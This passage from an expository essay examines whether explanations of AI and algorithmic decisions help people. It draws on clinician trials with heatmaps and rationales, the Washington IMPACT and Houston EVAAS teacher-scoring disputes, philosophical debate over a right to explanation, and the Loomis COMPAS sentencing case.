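With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The best estimate is that the heatmaps undid a fifth of the harm the model caused, but they may have undone more than half of it or made it slightly worse.

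Suppose a hospital's model is sound for most patients but biased for a share *b* of all patients. Without heatmaps, the AI improves diagnosis on average only if the gain for most patients, 2.9(1 − *b*), is greater than the loss for the rest, 11.3*b*, which requires *b* to be below about 20 percent. With heatmaps, the limit rises to about 33 percent, if the estimates are right. But if the model is biased for patients over 80, they would be better off without the AI, however small their share is.

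### Why a faithful heatmap can fail

One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density reveals age, rather than the lungs. The heatmaps faithfully showed the model's reason, which was as poor as the hour of Ana's loan application. Yet some clinicians saw a highlighted collarbone and still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

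Sarah Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model. The doctor has to work out for herself that the bones matter because they reveal age, and that the model is therefore not detecting pneumonia. A doctor who doesn't know that models take such shortcuts could just as easily conclude that the AI has found something in the bone.

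People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) mentions this worry from earlier research, but its own experiment gives it little support. Participants who saw explanations rated their trust in the AI at 4.40 out of 7, and those who saw none rated it at 4.45. Questionnaires may miss the effect, though. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that clinicians sometimes express scepticism about AI advice and follow it anyway.

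Checking also takes effort. In another experiment that Kraft and colleagues cite, users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that time pressure and heavy workloads encourage people to rely on opaque systems. Jabbour's participants had no patients waiting, so heatmaps might help even less in a hospital. But doctors may also be more careful with real patients than with a survey.

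### Overreliance and underreliance

The clinicians in Jabbour's study showed overreliance, meaning they followed an AI system's advice when it was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more extreme case. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

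Doctors can agree with a wrong AI suggestion without overrelying on it, because a difficult case can mislead both the doctor and the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9 percent of the time. Doctors who could not see the suggestion still gave that diagnosis in 40.4 percent of such cases, and the difference was not statistically significant.

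Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and got the diagnosis wrong in 16 percent of cases. The same group can make both errors. The participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations and did not accept about 16 percent of the correct ones. Persuading them to trust AI more would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, so they need a way to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

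To measure the effect of explanations, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half of the participants also saw the words that LIME identified as influencing the AI. Participants without explanations scored 55.5 percent alone and 53.9 percent after the advice. Those with explanations went from 53.9 to 56.3 percent.

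The AI in the first of these results was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers selected the reviews so that its advice was right on exactly half of them. Anyone who followed it every time would have scored 50 percent, so it is misleading for Buijsman to present the result as an 86 percent accurate system failing to improve people's decisions. Better evidence of underreliance is that when people had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 29.6 percent of the time without explanations, and 38.9 percent with them.

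*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports the experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate AI assistant did worse than recruiters with a less accurate one. The recruiters had to pick out job applicants with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua checked their choices against scores from an OECD survey of adult skills. On average, recruiters with either the 85 percent accurate AI or the 75 percent accurate AI did better than recruiters with none. The 75 percent group's advantage over the 85 percent group was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions.

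Dell'Acqua explains the result with a mathematical model of effort. In a simplified version, a recruiter checks an application herself only if the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds the effort of checking, and checking always reveals the truth. If the effort is 0.2, she checks all the advice of the 75 percent accurate AI and is always right, but she checks none of the advice of the 85 percent accurate AI and is right 85 percent of the time. An explanation that reduced the effort to 0.1 would lead her to check the better AI as well. Jabbour's heatmaps did not make checking much easier, because a doctor who distrusted one still had to diagnose the patient from scratch.

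Doctors can also do worse than an AI system that performs well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several randomized trials. In a 2024 trial, the language model GPT-4 performed strongly alone, but doctors who could consult it did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial, AI support improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

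### Trials in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the large trial most favourable to explanations. In it, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification of each, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Radiologists shown the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only a diagnosis.

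Spitzer and colleagues conclude that rationales help doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often with a rationale (30.4 percent) and without one (30.6 percent, where the AI's brief remarks were also wrong). GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote rationales, at 80 percent against 75, so part of the gain may come from better advice. Rationales still had an advantage after adjusting for the correctness of the advice, but they had no significant effect in the cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong. The radiologists also seem not to have examined the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8 percent of the time if the rationale was correct and 94.0 percent if it was not.

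*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written explanations. The explanations made people's reliance on AI slightly more appropriate overall but did not help them reject wrong advice.

| How often people resisted wrong advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 40.0% | 37.7% |

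The rows are not comparable because Schemmer and colleagues counted only people who had been right before they saw the advice. But explanations made no clear difference to resistance in any of the three experiments. They seem to have worked mainly by persuading people, which is useful when the AI is right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) takes much the same view of explanations in medicine and adds that expertise matters. In experiments on skin disease, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

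Kraft and colleagues obtained a better result with eight professionals who marked brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. When the professionals marked a recording themselves first and then used the AI to check their work, their median performance was about 30 percent better with a transparent version of the AI than with an opaque one. The transparent version showed the AI's confidence and decision threshold as well as the signals behind each detection, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also measured performance against the standard they had used to train the AI, which favours anyone who agrees with the AI. Still, the professionals could compare each explanation with a short stretch of signal that they knew how to read. Marking the recording first took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

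The type of explanation probably matters too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies involving clinicians. Several of them linked explanations that use similar cases or medical concepts to better decisions. Methods that highlight influential regions, as Jabbour's heatmaps did, more often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers consider this whole body of research methodologically fragile.

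### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

A short formula shows how Buijsman's argument from outcomes works. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *f* the share of those in which the doctor also ends up right, and *r* the share of the AI's errors that she corrects. The accuracy of her decisions is then

*af* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Suppose a doctor accepts 95 percent of an AI's correct advice. If the AI is right in 90 percent of cases and she corrects only 10 percent of its errors, she is right in 86.5 percent of cases. If the AI is right in 85 percent of cases but she corrects 60 percent of its errors, she is right in nearly 90 percent. So someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to prefer the less accurate AI if its explanations make errors that much easier to catch.

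The trials cast doubt on that "if", since their explanations did little to raise *r*. Buijsman replies that in studies where explanations failed to improve decisions, people also understood the AI no better than before, and were no better at predicting its next output, for instance. He infers that current methods do not really explain, so these studies are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. He also cites a few experiments in which explanations designed to make checking easy reduced overreliance. The reply is reasonable, but it gives hospitals a reason to want explanations that mostly do not exist yet.

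If explanations improve outcomes mainly by raising *f*, they only need to be plausible. The radiologists in Spitzer's study accepted correct diagnoses just as readily when the reasoning was wrong. An argument from outcomes alone might therefore favour a persuasive explanation over a faithful one, as long as the AI is usually right, and the same explanation would be dangerous if someone used it to mislead. Buijsman's argument is less vulnerable to this objection where he considers the longer term, because developers who want to fix a recurring error need to know its real cause.

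Buijsman's proposal to explain the decision instead of the model can be adopted without waiting for better methods. In one of his examples, an AI suggests hypotheses and further tests for a patient who may have sepsis, and the doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results. In another, a radiologist and an AI read each mammogram independently, and either can send the woman for further tests. In a third, a health insurer's AI approves straightforward claims, and an employee decides the rest without AI help, so that a person can explain every refusal.

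In Jabbour's experiment, the AI rated the same diagnoses that the clinicians had to make, which is the arrangement Buijsman advises against. But a clinician misled by the biased model could still have explained her diagnosis in purely medical terms, by pointing to the patient's breathlessness and a faint shadow on the X-ray. Such an explanation does not show that she would have reached the same diagnosis without the AI. The proposal therefore needs the stricter condition that the doctor form her own view before seeing the AI's output or without seeing it at all. The mammogram and insurance examples meet this condition.

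AI suggestions may help less when doctors form a hypothesis before seeing them. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions were of little use to such doctors, but in the 2026 trial in *AI Consilium*, AI support improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion.

The sepsis example is harder to defend. In Spitzer's trial, the list of five diagnoses was the least helpful form of advice. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list makes people less likely to think of anything not on it. An AI that proposes hypotheses and tests could narrow a doctor's thinking in the same way. She could then use the tests she ordered to explain her diagnosis, but be unable to explain why she hadn't ordered a crucial test.

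### Who answers for the decision

Suppose a doctor treats an 82-year-old man for pneumonia because an AI rated it likely, but he actually has heart failure. If she had his X-ray and test results and the time to study them, she could have checked the AI's rating, and she is responsible for not doing so. But when hundreds of professionals lose 11 points of accuracy on average, individual carelessness is a poor explanation. A hospital that shows its staff such ratings can foresee that some will follow the wrong ones, so it shares the responsibility, especially if it has not tested the system on patients like this man.

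But if the AI predicts sepsis from a pattern that no human can see, she cannot confirm the prediction. Her signature can then mean at most that the hospital approved the system for patients like hers, that nothing she could observe contradicted the prediction, and that the treatment was reasonable given the risk. She should answer for those judgements, but not for the prediction itself, because only the developers or the hospital could have prevented that error. Buijsman notes that philosophers disagree about whether such cases leave nobody responsible, but he thinks opacity makes the error harder to account for either way. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises deciding, before anyone uses the system, whether the vendor, the institution or the clinician is accountable.

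The law may make overreliance worse. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a randomized trial in more than one country, lay people acted as jurors and physicians as medical experts. They considered a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient had then got worse. Both groups judged whether the doctor had acted as other careful doctors might have. If following the AI protects a doctor from liability, as the trial's title indicates, a doctor who doubts the AI takes a personal risk by acting on her doubts.

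A heatmap could put the doctor in an even worse position. A lawyer could ask why she ignored the highlighted collarbone, although Jabbour's results give the hospital little reason to expect that she would have understood what the highlighting meant.

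## Teachers dismissed by a score nobody could explain

Teachers in Washington, D.C., and Houston lost their jobs partly because of statistical scores, and they could find nobody to explain how the software had calculated the scores. The scores came from value-added models, which use students' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributes to their learning. These models are much simpler than neural networks, but they were opaque to teachers, mainly because companies kept them secret and also because few people have the statistical training to follow them.

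### IMPACT in Washington

In 2009, only 8 percent of eighth graders in Washington, D.C.'s public schools were doing mathematics at grade level. That year the school district introduced IMPACT, an evaluation system that for the first time linked teachers' job ratings to their students' standardized test results. According to PBS's *D.C. Schools Chief Rhee Fires 241 Teachers Using New Evaluation System* (2010), its official aims included giving staff "a clear understanding of what defines excellence in their work".

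IMPACT combined several measures. In *Accountable to whom*, Pallas was particularly concerned about general teachers in grades four to eight, because half of their score came from a value-added model. An outside firm, Mathematica Policy Research, had developed the model, which was complex and proprietary.

In July 2010 the district's chancellor, Michelle Rhee, announced that she was dismissing 241 of about 4,000 teachers. Sawchuk (2010), in *New D.C. Evaluation Process Targets Hundreds for Firing*, reports that 165 had low IMPACT scores and 76 had licence problems. A year later the district dismissed another 288 employees because of their IMPACT results, according to The Washington Times (2011). In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh quotes Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs. Bax asked what could justify judging teachers by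 a score that the people using it could not explain.

Her question applies to some of the dismissals more than others. In IMPACT's first two years, the district dismissed 95 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, according to Education Next's *D.C.’s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement*. But most of Washington's teachers had no value-added score of their own. For them, Education Next reports, classroom observations made up 75 percent of the total score and the school's value-added result only 5 percent. Many of the dismissed teachers therefore probably failed because of what an observer saw in their lessons, which the observer could have explained to them.

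### EVAAS in Houston

The Houston Independent School District began rating teachers by value-added scores in the school year 2011–12. It used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes in some detail. EVAAS compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. The software then divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. Leaving out many complications, the result is

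index = (students' average growth − state average growth) / standard error.

An index below −2 gave a teacher the lowest of five ratings, "well below". Suppose Leah teaches fifth-grade mathematics and her students fall 3 points short of average growth. If the standard error is 1.4, her index is −2.14 and she gets the lowest rating. If it is 1.6, perhaps because her class is smaller, the same shortfall gives her an index of −1.88 and the second-lowest rating.

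For most of this period, student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of its ineffective teachers, defined as those with an index of −2 or lower. Principals were judged partly by whether the district met this goal. Between 20 and 25 percent of the teachers rated ineffective left in each of the next few years. The district denied that it dismissed anyone because of the score alone, but the court found evidence that it had, including letters that gave value-added scores as the ground for termination.

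Nobody in Houston could check the scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the results, and it admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than a teacher would.

If a teacher did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The scores depend on each other because each one compares a teacher with other teachers.

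An error in one teacher's data can change a colleague's score. Suppose there are only ten teachers, and nine classes improve by 10 points while Leah's improves by 8. The average is 9.8, so she is 1.8 points below it. If someone then types 30 instead of 10 for one of her colleagues, the average rises to 11.8, and Leah is 3.8 points below it. She could check the results of every student she taught without finding anything wrong. With thousands of teachers, a single error would matter far less, but the district calculated scores to two decimal places, and a hundredth of a point could separate one rating from the next.

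### The 2017 ruling

The local teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. Theirs was one of more than a dozen such lawsuits around the country, according to Education Week (2017). The district asked the court to end the case without a trial, and in May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, rejected that request on one of the teachers' four claims and granted it on the other three.

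The successful claim concerned procedural due process. The US Constitution forbids states from depriving people of property without due process of law, and most of Houston's teachers had a protected property interest in their jobs, at least until their contracts ran out. Before dismissing such a teacher, a district must tell her the reason in enough detail for her to show any error in it.

Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so they could not be retested. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough, and that the controllers should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. Houston had likewise given its teachers an overview of EVAAS, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to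 them, but no way to verify a score. Smith thought the teachers had the stronger case in one respect, because a urine test detects a physical substance by a widely accepted method, while experts disagree about whether value-added models measure good teaching.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. The court held that if a public agency makes decisions this important with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and let the company keep its secrets.

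The other claims failed. The teachers argued that the scores were so biased and erratic that using them was irrational, but the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. The teachers also called the system unconstitutionally vague, but Smith answered that they knew they could lose their jobs over a low score and had a general description of how EVAAS worked. They also lost their equal protection claim, which concerned an alleged practice of adjusting classroom ratings to match EVAAS scores.

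The ruling therefore protects a teacher's ability to check that the software calculated her score correctly, but not her interest in a score that measures good teaching. Suppose Leah is an exactly average teacher. If the standard error is right and chance errors follow a bell curve, her correctly calculated index will still fall below −2 in about 2.3 percent of years, and checking the arithmetic would not help her. Over three years, she has nearly a 7 percent chance of getting the lowest rating at least once.

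The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers. It also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Houston had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the union's local president did not expect the district to find a contractor that would meet the court's standard.

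### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh argues for a moral right to explanation, which people would have even where no law recognizes it. She takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats a right as a limit on what individuals or institutions may do at their own discretion. On her reading, such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects this interest better than the alternatives. The burden it imposes must also be tolerable, so that nobody could reasonably reject the limit.

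This interest is informed self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh describes as a cluster of abilities to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning around existing rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of these things. The police arrest him without naming a charge, so he cannot show that he is innocent, and he could not have avoided breaking rules he did not know.

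Leah is in a similar position. She does not know the scoring method, so she cannot give the school board useful comments on it, work out what to change in her teaching to raise her score, or show that −2.14 is the wrong number.

According to Vredenburgh, this interest matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. Those at the top make rules for others and back them with sanctions, so they can abuse their power. They also lack knowledge that people lower down have. Houston's administrators did not know what happened in Leah's classroom, so they could treat her unfairly without meaning to.

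Leah could resign, so it is debatable whether she can avoid the district. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that matter for justice, because the benefits of taking part are so high. Leah needs some teaching job, though not necessarily this one. But the district told the court that 42 states and Washington, D.C., used some measure of student performance to evaluate teachers, so she might well face a similar score elsewhere. Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right extends in the labour market.

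Vredenburgh still has to show that only an explanation will do, since a sceptic could say that people just need evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Nobody explained the rejections to him, but knowing his score was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people in Behm's place would not have realized that they had grounds to complain, because it takes knowledge to see what is objectionable about using a particular test or piece of data.

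The reply also applies to Leah. Her index is evidence, but she may have no idea what could be wrong with it. The Houston plaintiffs said that teachers of high-achieving students and of students still learning English were more likely to get low scores. A teacher who does not know what the model compares has no reason to suspect that her choice of class affected her rating.

### What the district would owe a teacher

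Vredenburgh thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, both based on the rules the institutions apply. A *rule-based normative explanation* states the rule and the main reasons for it, or the reasons it applies to the case. In Leah's case, the district would say that it dismisses teachers whose students progress much less than the state average, and explain why it considers this a sign of poor teaching. She could then dispute the reasons, or argue that they do not apply to a class like hers.

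A *rule-based causal explanation* describes what generally causes the results that the rule rewards. The district might tell Leah that regular small-group work with students who have fallen behind tends to raise their growth, if research supports this. This does not explain how the software produced her score. Vredenburgh prefers this kind of explanation partly because it discourages gaming. Knowing what helps students learn gives a teacher a reason to teach better, whereas a teacher who knows only which inputs the model uses may look for ways to change them.

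The remaining condition is tolerable cost. Vredenburgh considers the worry that an explanation simple enough for Leah to understand may leave out what she needs, while a fuller one would be useless to her without training. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this but cost the institution too much.

She thinks institutions should explain their rules in general terms, and people should have free access to experts and advocates who can help them use the explanation. One of her models is the union representative, who explains managers' policies to workers and argues on the workers' behalf. Such experts can notice patterns that no individual could. For example, a representative who heard from dozens of teachers with low scores might see that most of them taught students who were still learning English.

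The Houston case shows a weakness in this proposal. The district described its method in general terms, and the teachers had a union with an expert. But the description did not help anyone find errors in a particular score, and the expert could not reproduce the scores without the rest of the code and data. Vredenburgh argues that knowing the general rules is often enough to correct mistakes, and gives the example of an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients false debt notices because it assumed that they earned the same amount every fortnight. Once people knew the rule, those with seasonal work could see why their notices were wrong. The fault there was in the rule itself, whereas a Houston score might have been wrong because of a typing error in another teacher's record, which nobody could find by knowing the rule.

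However, the theory also considers what a system distributes and how much is at stake. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only very abstract and slightly inaccurate explanations. She would often tolerate this in a system that distributes benefits. If the stakes are high and the system distributes harms, or goods to which people are entitled, she would rule it out unless people have the opportunity to understand how to comply with its rules. Leah already has her job, and the law treats her interest in it as a kind of property, so Vredenburgh would probably forbid a secret score that could end her contract. The same score might be acceptable for choosing among applicants for a vacancy.

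The same problem arises without software. A principal who dismissed Leah for being "not a good fit" and refused to say more would leave her no better able to defend herself than SAS did. Vredenburgh applies the right to any institution whose fairness and legitimacy depend on informed self-advocacy. She notes that welfare offices employ caseworkers because welfare rules are hard to follow even without an algorithm. Software makes the problem more pressing because managers can use it to dismiss people automatically and explain even less.

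She also admits that an explanation is worth little by itself. A teacher who learns why she lost her job still needs an appeals process to get it back. And if people depend heavily on advice about how to satisfy an institution because good positions are scarce, it may be better to create more good positions than to explain how to compete for them.

### Other foundations for the right

In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2022) base the right on informed consent. A company that asks people to accept its terms cannot tell them everything a learning system will later do with their data, so their consent is never fully informed. Kim and Routledge argue that by asking for consent anyway, the company invites people to trust it and commits itself to answering for what happens. People the system harms can then demand an explanation of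 what went wrong, and those it hasn't harmed can ask for an update to decide whether to keep trusting the company. This argument fits an app or a credit card better than a school district, because Leah's employer imposed EVAAS on her, and Kim and Routledge concede that a right to explanation loses much of its justification where consent is unnecessary.

Another approach distinguishes practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand the important facts of one's own life. Practical agency supports much the same claims as informed self-advocacy. Cognitive agency goes further and gives a teacher a claim to know why she lost her job, even if she has since retired and can't use the answer. She would need less detail than she would for self-advocacy. It might be enough to learn roughly how the score works, what its known flaws are,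 and that the district chose not to pay for corrections.

In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) appeal to deliberative agency, the capacity to reach judgements and make plans for one's own reasons. A teacher deciding whether to appeal, move to another district or leave the profession needs to know why her employer dismissed her. Withholding the reasons can undermine her choice much as a lie would. On their view, the right to an explanation holds only if the information is important to the person's central goals and someone is responsible for whether she can get it, regardless of whether a person or a machine did most of the deciding.

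Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count Grant and colleagues among the philosophers who accept a right to explanation but think informed self-advocacy is not a deep enough foundation for it. Grant, Behrends and Basl focus on what decision-makers owe the people they decide about, which shifts attention from Leah's abilities to the district's conduct. Even if Leah had never wanted to contest anything, it is hard to see how officials gave her case proper consideration if they ended her contract because of a number they could not check and did not try to check.

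### Whether other protections would work better

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right, because it would be unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to secure what matters. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies elsewhere.

The Houston case gives some support to the objection that the right is superfluous, because the teachers won by relying on due process, which long predates algorithms. Vredenburgh could accept this, since she sees her argument as a moral basis for several existing laws, including due process. But due process binds public employers and not private schools, and it covers a teacher on a fixed-term contract only until the term ends. Teachers without this protection are just as unable to defend themselves, so a moral right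 would not be superfluous for them.

Nor was an explanation impossible to obtain. SAS knew how its own software worked and chose not to say.

The third charge is more serious. Suppose an independent auditor, bound to secrecy, reran all of SAS's calculations and corrected every error. The auditor would catch the mistyped 30 that Leah could never have found, without Leah having to understand anything. For mistakes of this kind, an audit is clearly better than an explanation. It might also satisfy the court if the auditor worked for the teachers, because Smith required that they have a chance to test their scores.

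An audit of the arithmetic would miss errors in the test scores themselves, though. PBS's *Study concludes Rhee’s Impact improved DC teachers* mentions reports of sudden and often large test gains that levelled off once there was more security. If someone at Leah's students' previous school had corrected their answer sheets, the students would arrive with high scores that they could not repeat, and they would seem to have learned almost nothing from her, even if every calculation was correct. Leah knows that children with excellent results came to her barely able to do long division, but this helps her only if someone has told her that her score depends on their results from the year before.

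Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. How rare they are depends on the type of decision. They may well be common when a score relies on records of a situation that the affected person knows much better than the institution does, as a teacher knows her class. So even if the objection succeeds against a right covering all algorithmic decisions, teachers may still have a good claim to know at least what the score compares.

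### Explanations that leave out the reason

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want. One way to explain an event is to name a difference-maker, a factor without which it would not have happened. But a true difference-maker can be the wrong one to cite. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long history of loans. She may still want to know why this matters. The bank might treat a loan history as evidence of responsible borrowing, or it might use loan history because it correlates with wealth. The second basis is less fair, and the explanation does not show which one the bank used.

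Leah would face the same difficulty if the district told her only that her students' growth fell 3 points short. She also needs to know why the district treats this as her failure. Taylor thinks that people often want a reason of this sort, and that asking a machine for its reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor infers that a right to explanation may demand something that cannot exist.

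This is a good argument against expecting reasons from the software, but Leah can ask the district. Jongepier and Keymolen argue more generally that the human beings behind the machine owe people explanations. Taylor accepts that a system can reflect the reasons of the institution using it, but objects that institutions often hide their reasons too. That is a complaint about secrecy, and Taylor agrees that people could reasonably ask a secretive company for its reasons if it became more open. Taylor also sees no barrier in principle to finding difference-makers in simple systems. The objection is therefore much weaker against a value-added model than against a neural network that nobody understands.

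Taylor also worries about the burden on institutions, which would have to accept far more scrutiny than banks or employers ever have. The extra burden on Houston would have been modest, because Texas law already gives a teacher facing dismissal a hearing where she can hear the evidence, question witnesses and present her own case.

Huang and Grote consider whether counterfactual explanations can meet some of these objections, since they are easy to produce and can, under certain conditions, identify factors that actually made a difference to the outcome. But they conclude that these explanations are a poor way to find errors in data. The district could truthfully have told Leah that she would have avoided the lowest rating with 0.3 points more growth, but this would not have led her to the mistake in her colleague's record.

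Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes rather than by explanations. If a system consistently favours the rich, for example, that is reason enough to object to it, whatever the cause. This proposal can be tested in Washington, where the evidence on IMPACT's outcomes is fairly good. Education Next credits IMPACT with raising the quality of teaching and student achievement. According to Education Week (2019), the system was still showing positive results a decade after it began, and weaker teachers were still leaving at higher rates than strong ones. By then the district had reduced the weight of value-added scores and added student surveys. Since IMPACT also included observations, coaching and bonuses of up to $25,000, these results do not show that the value-added model itself did any good.

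Even if it did, Bax's question would remain. An audit of outcomes could show that about 23 in every 1,000 average teachers get the lowest rating each year by bad luck, but not that Leah is one of them. A district might reasonably accept this error rate when deciding who gets extra training, but a teacher who may lose her career wants someone to examine her case. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and it protects this part of the teachers' claim least.

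### Decisions without fixed criteria

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, accept that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy but deny that it can support a general right. To serve this interest, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker must discover the criteria along the way.

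Hiring is a plausible example. A principal hiring a drama teacher may find out what the school needs only by watching the candidates work with students. If she had to give every rejected candidate reasons they could check, she might fall back on years of experience and formal qualifications, and hire a worse teacher. Cordasco and Véliz find the same trade-off in human decisions and in AI systems. If they are right, a general duty to give full explanations would systematically lower the quality of such decisions, and Vredenburgh's third condition has to account for that loss.

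EVAAS, SAS's software, applied a fixed standard to every teacher rather than making open-ended decisions. What counts as good teaching is an open question, but the district had already chosen growth in test scores as its measure. Telling teachers how the software applied it would not have made any score less accurate. At most it might have encouraged some of them to teach to the test, which they already had reason to do.

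The objection has more force against the classroom observations that decided most ratings in Washington. An observer who must defend every mark may start to reward whatever is easiest to point to, such as a lesson objective written on the board, and overlook a teacher's skill in drawing out a shy child. Requiring explanations could then make the ratings worse. But Cordasco and Véliz also hold that a substantial explanation may still be owed for reasons of legality, fairness or trust, and a dismissed public employee has a strong claim to one on all three grounds. A rejected applicant for the drama post has a much weaker claim, because she lost nothing she already had.

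## A prison sentence informed by a secret risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a drive-by shooting. He denied this, but the plea agreement let the judge take the shooting charges into account without convicting him of them. The judge also had a report showing that Loomis scored high on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely people are to commit further crimes. The judge ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

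Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not reveal how it calculated the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which allows judges to consider such scores, within limits.

### What Loomis could check

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis saw the same report as the judge. It listed his three scores and 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could check these answers against his own record.

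Loomis could not find out how much each answer counted toward his risk score, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. He also did not know which group COMPAS had compared him with. His expert witness testified that the court could not tell whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

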